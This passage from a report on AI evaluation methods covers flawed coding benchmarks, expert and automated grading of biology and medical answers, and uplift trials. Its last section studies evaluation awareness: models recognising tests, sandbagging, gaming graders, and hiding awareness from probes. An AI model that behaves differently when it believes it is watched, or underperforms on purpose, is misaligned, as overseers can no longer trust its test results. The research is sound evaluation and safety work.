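|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
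| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Every row shows a clear gap in level, but the trend shrinks or reverses depending on the sample. The size of the gap also varies a lot between projects. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it is unclear whether pytest has stricter standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

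METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a change after a maintainer comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The models METR tested are also old by now. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Those tasks aren't comparable with METR's, but the result makes it less likely that newer models have closed the gap.

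The study grew out of a smaller one from 2025, METR's *Research Update*. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs on 18 tasks, but METR's own staff reviewed 15 of the changes and found none ready to merge.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests can also reject code that any maintainer would accept. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

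The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required the solution to be written in one way. For example, one task is to make a tool that draws diagrams of Python code recognise type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer's solution included a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails before any test has run.

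In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original change fixed three, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

Besides lowering scores, these flaws make the tests partly a measure of which models have seen the answers. A model that saw the original fix in its training data can supply the missing name from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its visible reasoning included a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for and roughly which version of the software introduced it.

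OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither count includes flaws that the filter missed.

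The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. People named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. The agents were worse than people at noticing this kind of error, which METR's maintainers also found.

METR's results may differ from OpenAI's because the two chose their samples differently. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks from three projects, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a good change, but it hadn't chosen the 31 at random. OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. If METR's assumption is somewhat wrong, maintainers would have accepted a few more changes, and the gap between passing the tests and being accepted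 would be slightly smaller.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, studied SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software work. In 25 of the stages, a test depended on a name or file path that the agent could not infer. Sections of code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable sections without one. Removing the affected tests left the models' ranking largely unchanged, so the ranking was more trustworthy than the scores. In four other benchmarks, the problem affected at least a third of the tasks when their descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, but almost none when the developers had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

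An evaluator can't expect errors from strict tests and errors from lax tests to cancel out, because they affect different models. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) says every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could then see how much of a model's score depends on the doubtful tasks.

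### FrontierCode and the maintainers' criteria

Better tests would catch more bugs, but they wouldn't detect working code that nobody wants to maintain. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to measure this too. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers decided what a change must do to be mergeable and turned this into criteria that software can apply.

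| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Hidden tests run the new code |
| It breaks nothing and follows the formatting rules | The project's own commands must finish without an error |
| The agent's new tests detect the problem | They must fail on the original code |
| It touches only what it needs to | A program checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with help from a model |
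| The code is readable and fits the project | A judge scores it against a written instruction |

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer would not merge a change that fails it, or a lesser mark of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. For example, a change scores 70% if it meets criteria totalling 70 of 100 points, including every blocker.

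To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, Lu and colleagues use a model to adapt the tests to the names the agent chose before running them. This accepts a wider range of correct solutions, but someone has to check that the model hasn't changed a test so that incorrect code passes. The check on the agent's own tests has a weakness too. A test that calls a new function will fail on the original code because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test checks nothing useful.

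One task shows how finely the criteria can capture a maintainer's view. The agent must create a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later edited the function to redirect warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. This solution fails one of FrontierCode's blockers, though it would pass a test of the program's output.

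People also tested the criteria before any model's score counted. Each task's author tried to pass with a wrong solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then wrote a correct but unusual one to see whether the criteria were too rigid. The author also had to write four solutions that would earn clearly different scores. A senior contributor and a Cognition researcher then reviewed the task, and the researchers solved a random subset of the tasks themselves. Testing the criteria with a wrong solution and an unusual correct one would improve almost any rubric, including the one for the refund agent.

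Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) keeps most of this method, but its tasks are larger and have 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. The prompt doesn't mention the second bug, but a careful programmer would find it by reading the code. That isn't true of the unstated requirements that OpenAI found in its audits, such as a particular name for a new function.

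### What the scores can and can't replace

When Cognition released version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. These scores don't measure the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change that clears every blocker can still lose points on quality, so the share of changes that clear them all is at least as high as the score and probably higher.

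Cognition also sells coding tools and trains its own models. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), its latest model scored 50.0% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. On version 2.0 it scored 23.9% and dropped from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared. Cognition published this drop, which suggests it did not rig the benchmark to favour its own model. But because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them, outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro.

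The benchmark shows that experts can write down much more of their standard than ordinary tests contain. At 40 hours for each of 150 tasks, the first version took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Cognition can now score any number of models without asking a maintainer to read each change. Lu and colleagues ran every model five times on each task at every level of reasoning effort. On the full set, that makes 750 changes per model at each level, far more than METR's four maintainers read for their whole study.

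It is less certain that the criteria reproduce maintainers' decisions. Lu and colleagues say that a project would approve any change that meets the criteria, and they report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, though elsewhere in the announcement they apply the 81% to all misclassifications. They don't report a blind review like METR's, in which maintainers who hadn't written the criteria would read a mix of high- and low-scoring changes. METR's 68% baseline suggests that such reviewers would often disagree with the people who wrote the criteria. Another maintainer might well have merged the `LOG_WARNING` change and tidied it up later. A fixed criterion gives the same answer every time, but that answer reflects one person's view of a question on which competent people differ.

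The criteria may also be stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, often because reviewers had found a subtle fault in that change. Correcting such faults is sensible, especially in security work, where a small mistake can let attackers in. But a low score can then reflect failure to meet a standard that the project's own contributors didn't meet either.

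Finally, the criteria are specific to particular tasks. The blocker about `LOG_WARNING` does not help anyone judge a change to a payment system, and a company deciding whether to merge a new AI-written change has no 40-hour rubric for it. The company can save a reviewer time by running its tests, checking the formatting and having a judge look for common faults, but someone who knows the code still has to decide whether the change belongs in it.

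## Biology, medicine and persuasion: where experts or human participants are needed

A maintainer who rejects working code is applying a standard that the tests don't cover. Evaluators need people for two other reasons. An automated judge may lack the knowledge to assess a response, such as a treatment plan with a dose that a pharmacist would recognise as too high. Or the outcome may occur in a laboratory or in someone's mind, where no transcript records it.

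When automated grading is missing specialist knowledge or an unwritten standard, an expert can supply it by reading the transcript. But reading can't establish outcomes outside the transcript, such as whether a model makes beginners better at laboratory work. Measuring that requires a laboratory experiment with beginners and a comparison group.

### The petunia test

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wanted to know how much language models could help with laboratory science. Trials with human participants were slow and expensive, so its researchers designed a substitute, which Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe in *Long-Form Tasks*. A model writes step-by-step instructions for reaching a given practical goal, and a judge scores them against a rubric that domain experts wrote.

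One task was to genetically modify a petunia so that it resists a pesticide but doesn't pass the change to other plants. A good answer is to put the new gene in the chloroplasts, small compartments in plant cells with their own DNA. Petunias inherit chloroplasts from the mother plant, so pollen is unlikely to spread the change.

The rubric has levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes every requirement of the levels below it. The judge works upwards and gives the highest level that the answer fully meets. The institute calls an answer feasible if it scores 5 or above. An answer below 5 lacks something essential and wouldn't work as written. The judge grades each answer ten times and the score is the median, so one or two stray gradings make little difference.

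The judge rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the next best model. Domain experts then regraded a small sample of the answers the judge had passed, and lowered the scores of more than 70% of that sample.

The judge and the experts differed mostly because the judge was too lenient about an explicit rule, rather than because the experts knew more biology. Both used the same rubric, and the experts kept closely to it instead of using their own discretion. The rubric required an answer to name the specific vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, which takes little specialist knowledge to check. Many answers proposed a generic vector, which the judge tended to accept and the experts did not.

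The scoring method increased the effect of this leniency, because the judge stops at the first failure and a single requirement can decide the whole score. An answer that misses one item at level 3 scores 2, even if it would otherwise have scored 8. The institute therefore also reports partial credits, which add up the points for each requirement. Taking the median of ten gradings cannot correct leniency that recurs in most of them.

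The 70% may come from very few answers, because the institute usually had two experts check five passed answers per task. The experts also saw only answers that the judge had passed, so they couldn't find good answers that it had failed. And a lower score doesn't prove that the instructions would fail. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes success much more likely. If the experts think it doesn't, the requirement should be dropped; otherwise, the rubric should state that a generic vector is wrong.

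Other weaknesses of the method do come from missing knowledge. The judge couldn't check facts, and it occasionally gave credit for information that wasn't in the answer. Answers that used a sound method missing from the rubric got low scores. After several rounds of changes to the rubric and the judge's instructions, its scores correlated strongly with experts' scores, but little of that work could be reused for the next task.

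### Later tests of biology answers

Persaud, Lee and colleagues at RAND reported a better result in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025). They had 11 models write instructions for common laboratory techniques. In preliminary checks, their automated grader matched human experts using the same rubrics, though they called for a more rigorous study. RAND later compared rubric methods and found that the judge's errors were also small on some biology material when it used the experts' own rubric. So a judge can come close to experts on this kind of work, but the petunia answers are a good reason to check each new rubric separately.

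Even when an automated grader agrees with experts about a written answer, the answer may not work in practice. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which models design DNA fragments that could get past a supplier's safety screening. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring may reject valid approaches and pass designs that wouldn't function biologically, and it plans to drop the test from future system cards.

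The problem with Anthropic's other written tests of known biological threats is that models now do very well on them. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the company's 0.80 mark on both long virology tasks. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts had averaged 0.22. Anthropic relied partly on people for the harder question of whether a model could replace the rare specialists a new weapons programme would need.

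Anthropic had panels of experts work with the model and rate how much it helped them, from 0 for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search to 4 for insights at the level of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0, so the result from a single chemist would have depended heavily on who was chosen.

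The experts also found errors that a less knowledgeable reader would have missed. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some figures for yields and doses were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model usually caught such errors, while others copied them into their plans. An automated judge with the same gaps in its knowledge could also miss these errors when scoring.

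### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI system, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) says that uplift usually means a change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI. It avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect. To interpret a finding of "no uplift", a reader therefore needs to know which task the researchers chose and what they compared the AI system with.

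Two studies from February 2026 show how much the task matters. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that had expert scores, novices with AI scored higher than the experts. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time.

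The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A model's test score can therefore overstate how well people will perform with its help, even on tasks done entirely on a computer.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the developers' safety classifiers. For eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocol or guidance on which materials to use.

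The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters and subject experts had predicted 27% and 12%.

The trial could have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.059). The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them more people in the AI group succeeded. After seeing the results, they designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help in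 the laboratory, and a very large effect is unlikely.

Machines did most of the scoring in this trial. They counted the cells, measured the DNA and read its sequence, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers hardly needed people as judges, but they did need participants, whom a panel of experts reading the chat logs could not have replaced.

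### Why written scores and laboratory results differ

A researcher on the trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why this ability didn't carry over to the trial. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a bad answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also starts from the premise that an untrained person's main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge.

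*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis published in November, reports that the models in the trial often gave participants wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. A judge with enough knowledge of biology could have found some of the evidence for this in the transcripts. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, but another trial is needed to test whether people who get better advice complete more experiments.

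The UK AI Security Institute's results are more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. It also reports that the institute's internal studies found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The protocol result is close to what Zhang and colleagues found for written work. The laboratory result is harder to compare with the 153-person trial. Some novices in that trial also succeeded without AI, so a success with AI only counts as uplift if a similar group without AI does worse.

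*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, concludes from the two February studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is the most natural reading, but the studies also differed in participants, length and measures of success.

Most laboratory trials have been far too small to settle whether AI provides uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten, in which the AI group seemed to do better. With five people in each group, one unusually skilled participant can change the result.

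Developers can also read too much into a small trial. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether Beam helped novices plan a dangerous biological project more than another model, Kimi K3, did. Reflection acknowledges that the participants did no laboratory work, that the result wasn't statistically significant and that one outlier had a large effect. It nevertheless concludes that neither model offers material uplift. A comparison between two models can't show how much either adds to an internet search, and a trial this small could easily miss a real effect.

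### Judges in medicine

Medical evaluations can need people for all three reasons at once. Scoring a discharge summary takes medical knowledge, clinicians may expect things that a general rubric leaves out, and the text doesn't show whether the patient recovered.

Use of such judges has grown quickly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies, of which seven appeared in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Where researchers compared the judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied substantially between tasks. Croxford and colleagues, for example, found strong agreement on summaries of several clinical documents. Summaries are easier to judge because the judge can compare them with the original records.

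In the review, only six of the 134 studies tried to make up for the judge's missing knowledge by retrieving medical material for it, such as clinical guidelines or drug references. The most common judge was GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so current judges may agree with experts more often. Researchers have tested judges least on the decisions that can most directly harm patients. Of the 54 studies of clinical decisions, 19 concerned diagnosis and screening, eight treatment, and five clinical safety and quality.

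A report of how well an AI judge agrees with clinicians should also say how well the clinicians agree with each other. Agreement between two AI models is not a substitute. In *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached a kappa of 0.87 when scoring clinical notes, which is high but doesn't show whether a doctor would have given the same scores.

Ruan and colleagues offer a good way to supply a judge with knowledge. Their benchmark covers 11 kinds of professional writing, including clinical notes, diagnoses and summaries of legal cases. Experts designed or checked a rubric for each kind, and every task comes with a reference answer written by a person. A model turns both the reference and the tested answer into checklists, and the judge compares them item by item. The judge only has to decide whether the two answers make the same claim, so it doesn't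 need to diagnose the patient. The method still needs experts to supply the knowledge, and the rubric for legal summaries alone took them more than ten hours.

A judge without a reference could miss wrong facts in an answer that has every heading a professional would expect. The tested models wrote something for more than 67% of the required items, but the best of them scored only 26.8% on a measure that counts both errors and omissions.

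Unwritten standards are easier to see in conversations about mental health. Anthropic has its internal policy experts read long conversations about disordered eating and publishes their observations instead of a score. They noticed that when users described restricting their food, Mythos 5.1 often calculated calorie figures, usually to persuade them to eat more. A grader using a rubric that covered only whether the model encouraged the user to eat might have counted this in its favour. The experts treated it as a risk, because such a user may turn the number into a target. A rubric can now include this problem, but even an expert can't tell from the conversation what the user did next.

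### Persuading simulated people

Persuasion is similar, because the outcome is what another person comes to believe. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a deceptive influence campaign on social media from start to finish. The company used a version with reduced safety training, because the fully trained models refuse such tasks. The model could open accounts, publish posts and track the response in a simulation of several social networks, which banned accounts and limited the model's activity. In one scenario it tried to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other to inflame divisions within a country.

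The model attempted each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. Its median scores at the hardest level were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. Those scores fall in the range Anthropic associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk, but the company called the result inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could not distinguish models near the threshold. The tier depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and whether their beliefs stay changed, but in this test Claude played the targets.

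A harder simulation would fix the problem with the maximum score, but a simulated user giving in would still show only that a model wrote a reply in which a character gave in. A simulated user may be more agreeable than a real one, or it may notice tricks that would fool a distracted person. The result therefore gives no reassurance, and until there is better evidence, a cautious developer would choose its safeguards as if the model had reached the tier.

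The simulation is still good evidence about the practical side of a campaign, because its records show whether the model opened the accounts and kept going after a ban. To measure the effect on beliefs, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to talk to the model or read something neutral, and ask for their views before, straight after and several weeks later. Since they couldn't ethically try to stop people from voting, they would have to choose a less harmful subject, explain the deception afterwards and accept some uncertainty about how far the result applies to elections.

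### Interpreting what someone meant

Some questions need human judgement even though everything relevant is in the transcript. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied one from qualitative research. They had five models explain, in one sentence per excerpt, what the speaker was trying to express in 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all 3,560 answers, and trained people rated a sample of 60.

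When an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated this description 4.89 out of 5, but the automated judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly said so. Another speaker said little more than "for math teacher" and "okay", which a model described as an account of extensive experience as an educator. People rated that description 2.22, and the judge gave it 5.

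The judge rewarded literal wording, while the people looked for meaning. This may not be a failure of understanding, because the judge wasn't given the people's rubric. It applied general measures of faithfulness, correctness and coherence from an Amazon service, whereas the people rated accuracy, nuance and clarity using descriptions written for this kind of research. A newer judge with the people's rubric might do much better, but the study didn't test that.

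The overall rankings were closer:

| Model | People's rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 |
| Command R+ | 5 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.60, which is weak evidence with only five models. Han and colleagues conclude that a judge is better for eliminating poor models than for choosing the best one, because their judge and people ranked the same two models lowest. The advice is sensible, but two random rankings of five models would share the same bottom two one time in ten. One of those two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also often stopped mid-sentence, which is easy to spot without any skill in interpretation.

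The people didn't agree closely with each other either. The reliability of a single person's ratings was between 0.49 and 0.55, where 1 would be perfect, and averaging three people's ratings raised it to between 0.74 and 0.78. One trained reader would therefore be a noisy replacement for the judge, so work like this needs several readers.

### When the experts are wrong

Expert answers can also be mistaken, and a judge that uses them to grade will repeat the mistake. Princeton's reviewers found wrong answer keys in tau-bench, and the same could happen in a specialist field. If a physicist makes a sign error in a long calculation and the model answers correctly, the judge will mark the model wrong, and nobody will notice unless someone works through both solutions.

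Correcting the answer key is then fair to the model, but it can introduce a bias. If researchers recheck only the answers they marked wrong, their corrections can only raise the score. When a model makes the same mistake as the expert, its answer counts as right and nobody rechecks it. Researchers should recheck some of the matching answers too. Where the answers differ, someone should compare the two solutions without knowing which came from the model.

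Experts can also have trouble comparing good work. In another exercise in the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked each team to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but independent experts couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Anthropic and its partner think the model largely closed the gap in expertise. The graders may also have been unable to see the remaining difference on paper. Specialists had noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model failed to mention, and a flaw like that might become obvious only when the plan was tried on infected plants in a field.

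Zhang and colleagues write that even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate language models. Their scores don't quite show that, because an expert who answers a question badly in 20 minutes may still recognise a good answer when given an explanation and time to look up the details. But their results do undermine treating one expert's quick opinion as the truth.

### What stronger judges change

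Of the three reasons for using people, the automated judge's lack of knowledge is the one that better models are most likely to remove. Models already outscore experts on many written questions, such as those about virology. The evidence that they can judge is less direct, because answering a question and grading someone else's answer are different skills. A judge closely related to the target model may also share its gaps in knowledge. If Mythos 5.1 lacks the real figure for a yield and invents a plausible one, a judge built on the same model may accept it.

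Whether a judge can apply experts' unwritten standards depends more on people writing them down, as maintainers did for software when they built FrontierCode's criteria, than on the judge's ability. A stronger judge may be better at guessing what experts usually want, and may be stricter about requirements like the petunia vector. But when one chemist gives a model 0 and two others compare it to a knowledgeable expert, the judge has no agreed standard to learn, and someone has to decide what the rating is supposed to measure.

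Even a perfect reader would have to predict outcomes that occur outside the transcript. Such predictions could become good enough for some purposes if repeated trials showed that written scores track laboratory results. In 2025, the experts' and forecasters' predictions were far too high for both groups, so evaluators can't yet rely on prediction alone.

Trials are slow, which is a serious weakness. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A trial's results may therefore describe a model that people have stopped using. Automated tests can cover the current model, but they measure only a substitute for the outcome that a trial measures directly. Developers can use these tests to decide when to run the next trial. A clear rise in the accuracy of laboratory advice, like the one Rodriguez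 and colleagues found, is a good reason to start one.

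## When the tested model recognises or games the test

Even a test with a precise policy, an accurate judge and expert reviewers can mislead, because the target model may behave differently in the test than in ordinary use. Suppose the refund agent recognises that its customer is simulated. It checks every approval with the manager, the ledger is perfect, and the judge correctly finds no false statements. In the real shop, the same agent might accept customers' claims without checking them, and the test scores would not reveal this, even though they were accurate for the test.

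Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort its score in either direction. The model may behave better because it expects to be checked, or worse because it expects that no real person will be harmed. In a capability test, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can also learn to do whatever it expects a grader to reward.

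### Cues from the task and from its surroundings

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of evaluation awareness. Some cues come from the task, such as unusual authority, access to secrets or contradictory goals. Others come from the simulated environment, such as a user who doesn't behave like a real person, tool results that contradict each other, or evidence of wrongdoing in a suspiciously convenient place. An evaluator can usually fix the environment, but the task is harder to change because a test of whether a model resists being shut down has to include a threat of shutdown.

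Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI laboratory. They had found that Petri's auditor, without enough guidance, invented implausible tools and obviously fake results, so they studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works and built a close imitation for the auditor to use. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one from the imitation and one from their own staff's use of Claude Code, and asked which was the test.

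On ordinary tasks, the best model chose correctly only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But on the sabotage scenarios, every model tested found the test more test-like than the real work, often because the stakes were high. The imitation had removed most of the cues in the environment but not those in the task. Souly and colleagues point out that task cues matter less if the model meets equally strange tasks in real use, because it would be just as likely to take those for tests.

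### Petri 2.0's two remedies

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to remove the avoidable cues by rewriting the vague seed instructions and adding a realism classifier. This model checks each of the auditor's moves before the target model sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it is implausible. The classifier has to leave cues that belong to the task itself. Anthropic admits that the boundary between the two kinds of cue is often unclear and that the classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

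Anthropic tested the remedies on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. It measured spoken evaluation awareness, meaning statements by the target model that it may be in a test. On Claude models, the median relative drop in such statements was 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. After a 47.3% drop, a model that had mentioned a test in 20% of transcripts would still mention one in about 10.5%.

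Most models misbehaved about as often after the remedies as before. That is mildly reassuring, since a model that behaved well only because it spotted the test should behave worse once the test is harder to spot. But the remedies may have reduced how often the models wrote about being tested more than how often they recognised it. Anthropic expected unstated recognition to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

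### Why fewer mentions do not show less awareness

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. The rate at which the model identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would have reported a drop even though the model had become better at recognising tests.

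The rate at which models say they are being tested doesn't fall with every release. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 says so significantly more often than earlier models did. A high rate is a useful warning, but a low rate is much harder to interpret. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the rate was high.

The measured rate of test recognition also depends on which versions of a conversation are counted. Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation when the target model mentions a test, so an evaluator who scores only the final version can miss the mention. Souly and colleagues therefore report figures for the final version, for any version and for the average across versions.

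One alternative is to ask models directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older ones.

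These figures show whether models can recognise a test when prompted, but a model working on a task may never do so unprompted. A model could also answer the prompt dishonestly. The choice of real transcripts affects the result, because every model tended to rate Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of other models. Li and colleagues found that a careless mix of transcripts can change which model appears most aware of being tested.

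Researchers can also examine a model with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could partly separate test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models studied. However, the probe's output barely predicted whether a model would mention a test (the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19). All the prompts in that comparison came from one honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness, so a strong correlation would have been hard to find.

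Probes for silent test awareness are hard to check, because nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test without saying so. To create known cases, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried ten probes and two other kinds of interpretability tool without giving them the symbol's meaning. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

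The trained model mostly reacted to exam-like questions. Without extra instructions, it used the symbol in 90.8% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in none of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about subtle scenarios like Petri's. But exam questions are an easy case and the tools failed even there, which is a good reason not to treat a probe's failure to find awareness as proof that a model doesn't know it is being tested.

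### The realism win rate

An evaluator can instead measure how realistic the scenario is. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) paired a test transcript with each transcript in a set of real ones and had a judge pick out the test in each pair. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly. If the judge is wrong in 8 of 25 pairs, the rate is 32%. A test that the judge couldn't distinguish from real use would score about 50%.

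Kissane and colleagues used five scenarios in which the target model had to fix a program but couldn't pass one of the tests honestly, and the user had told it not to change the tests. In Petri's usual set-up, the auditor made up the program, the tools and the system prompt. In the new version, the auditor could use real ones from a library. Over 50 audits of each version, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

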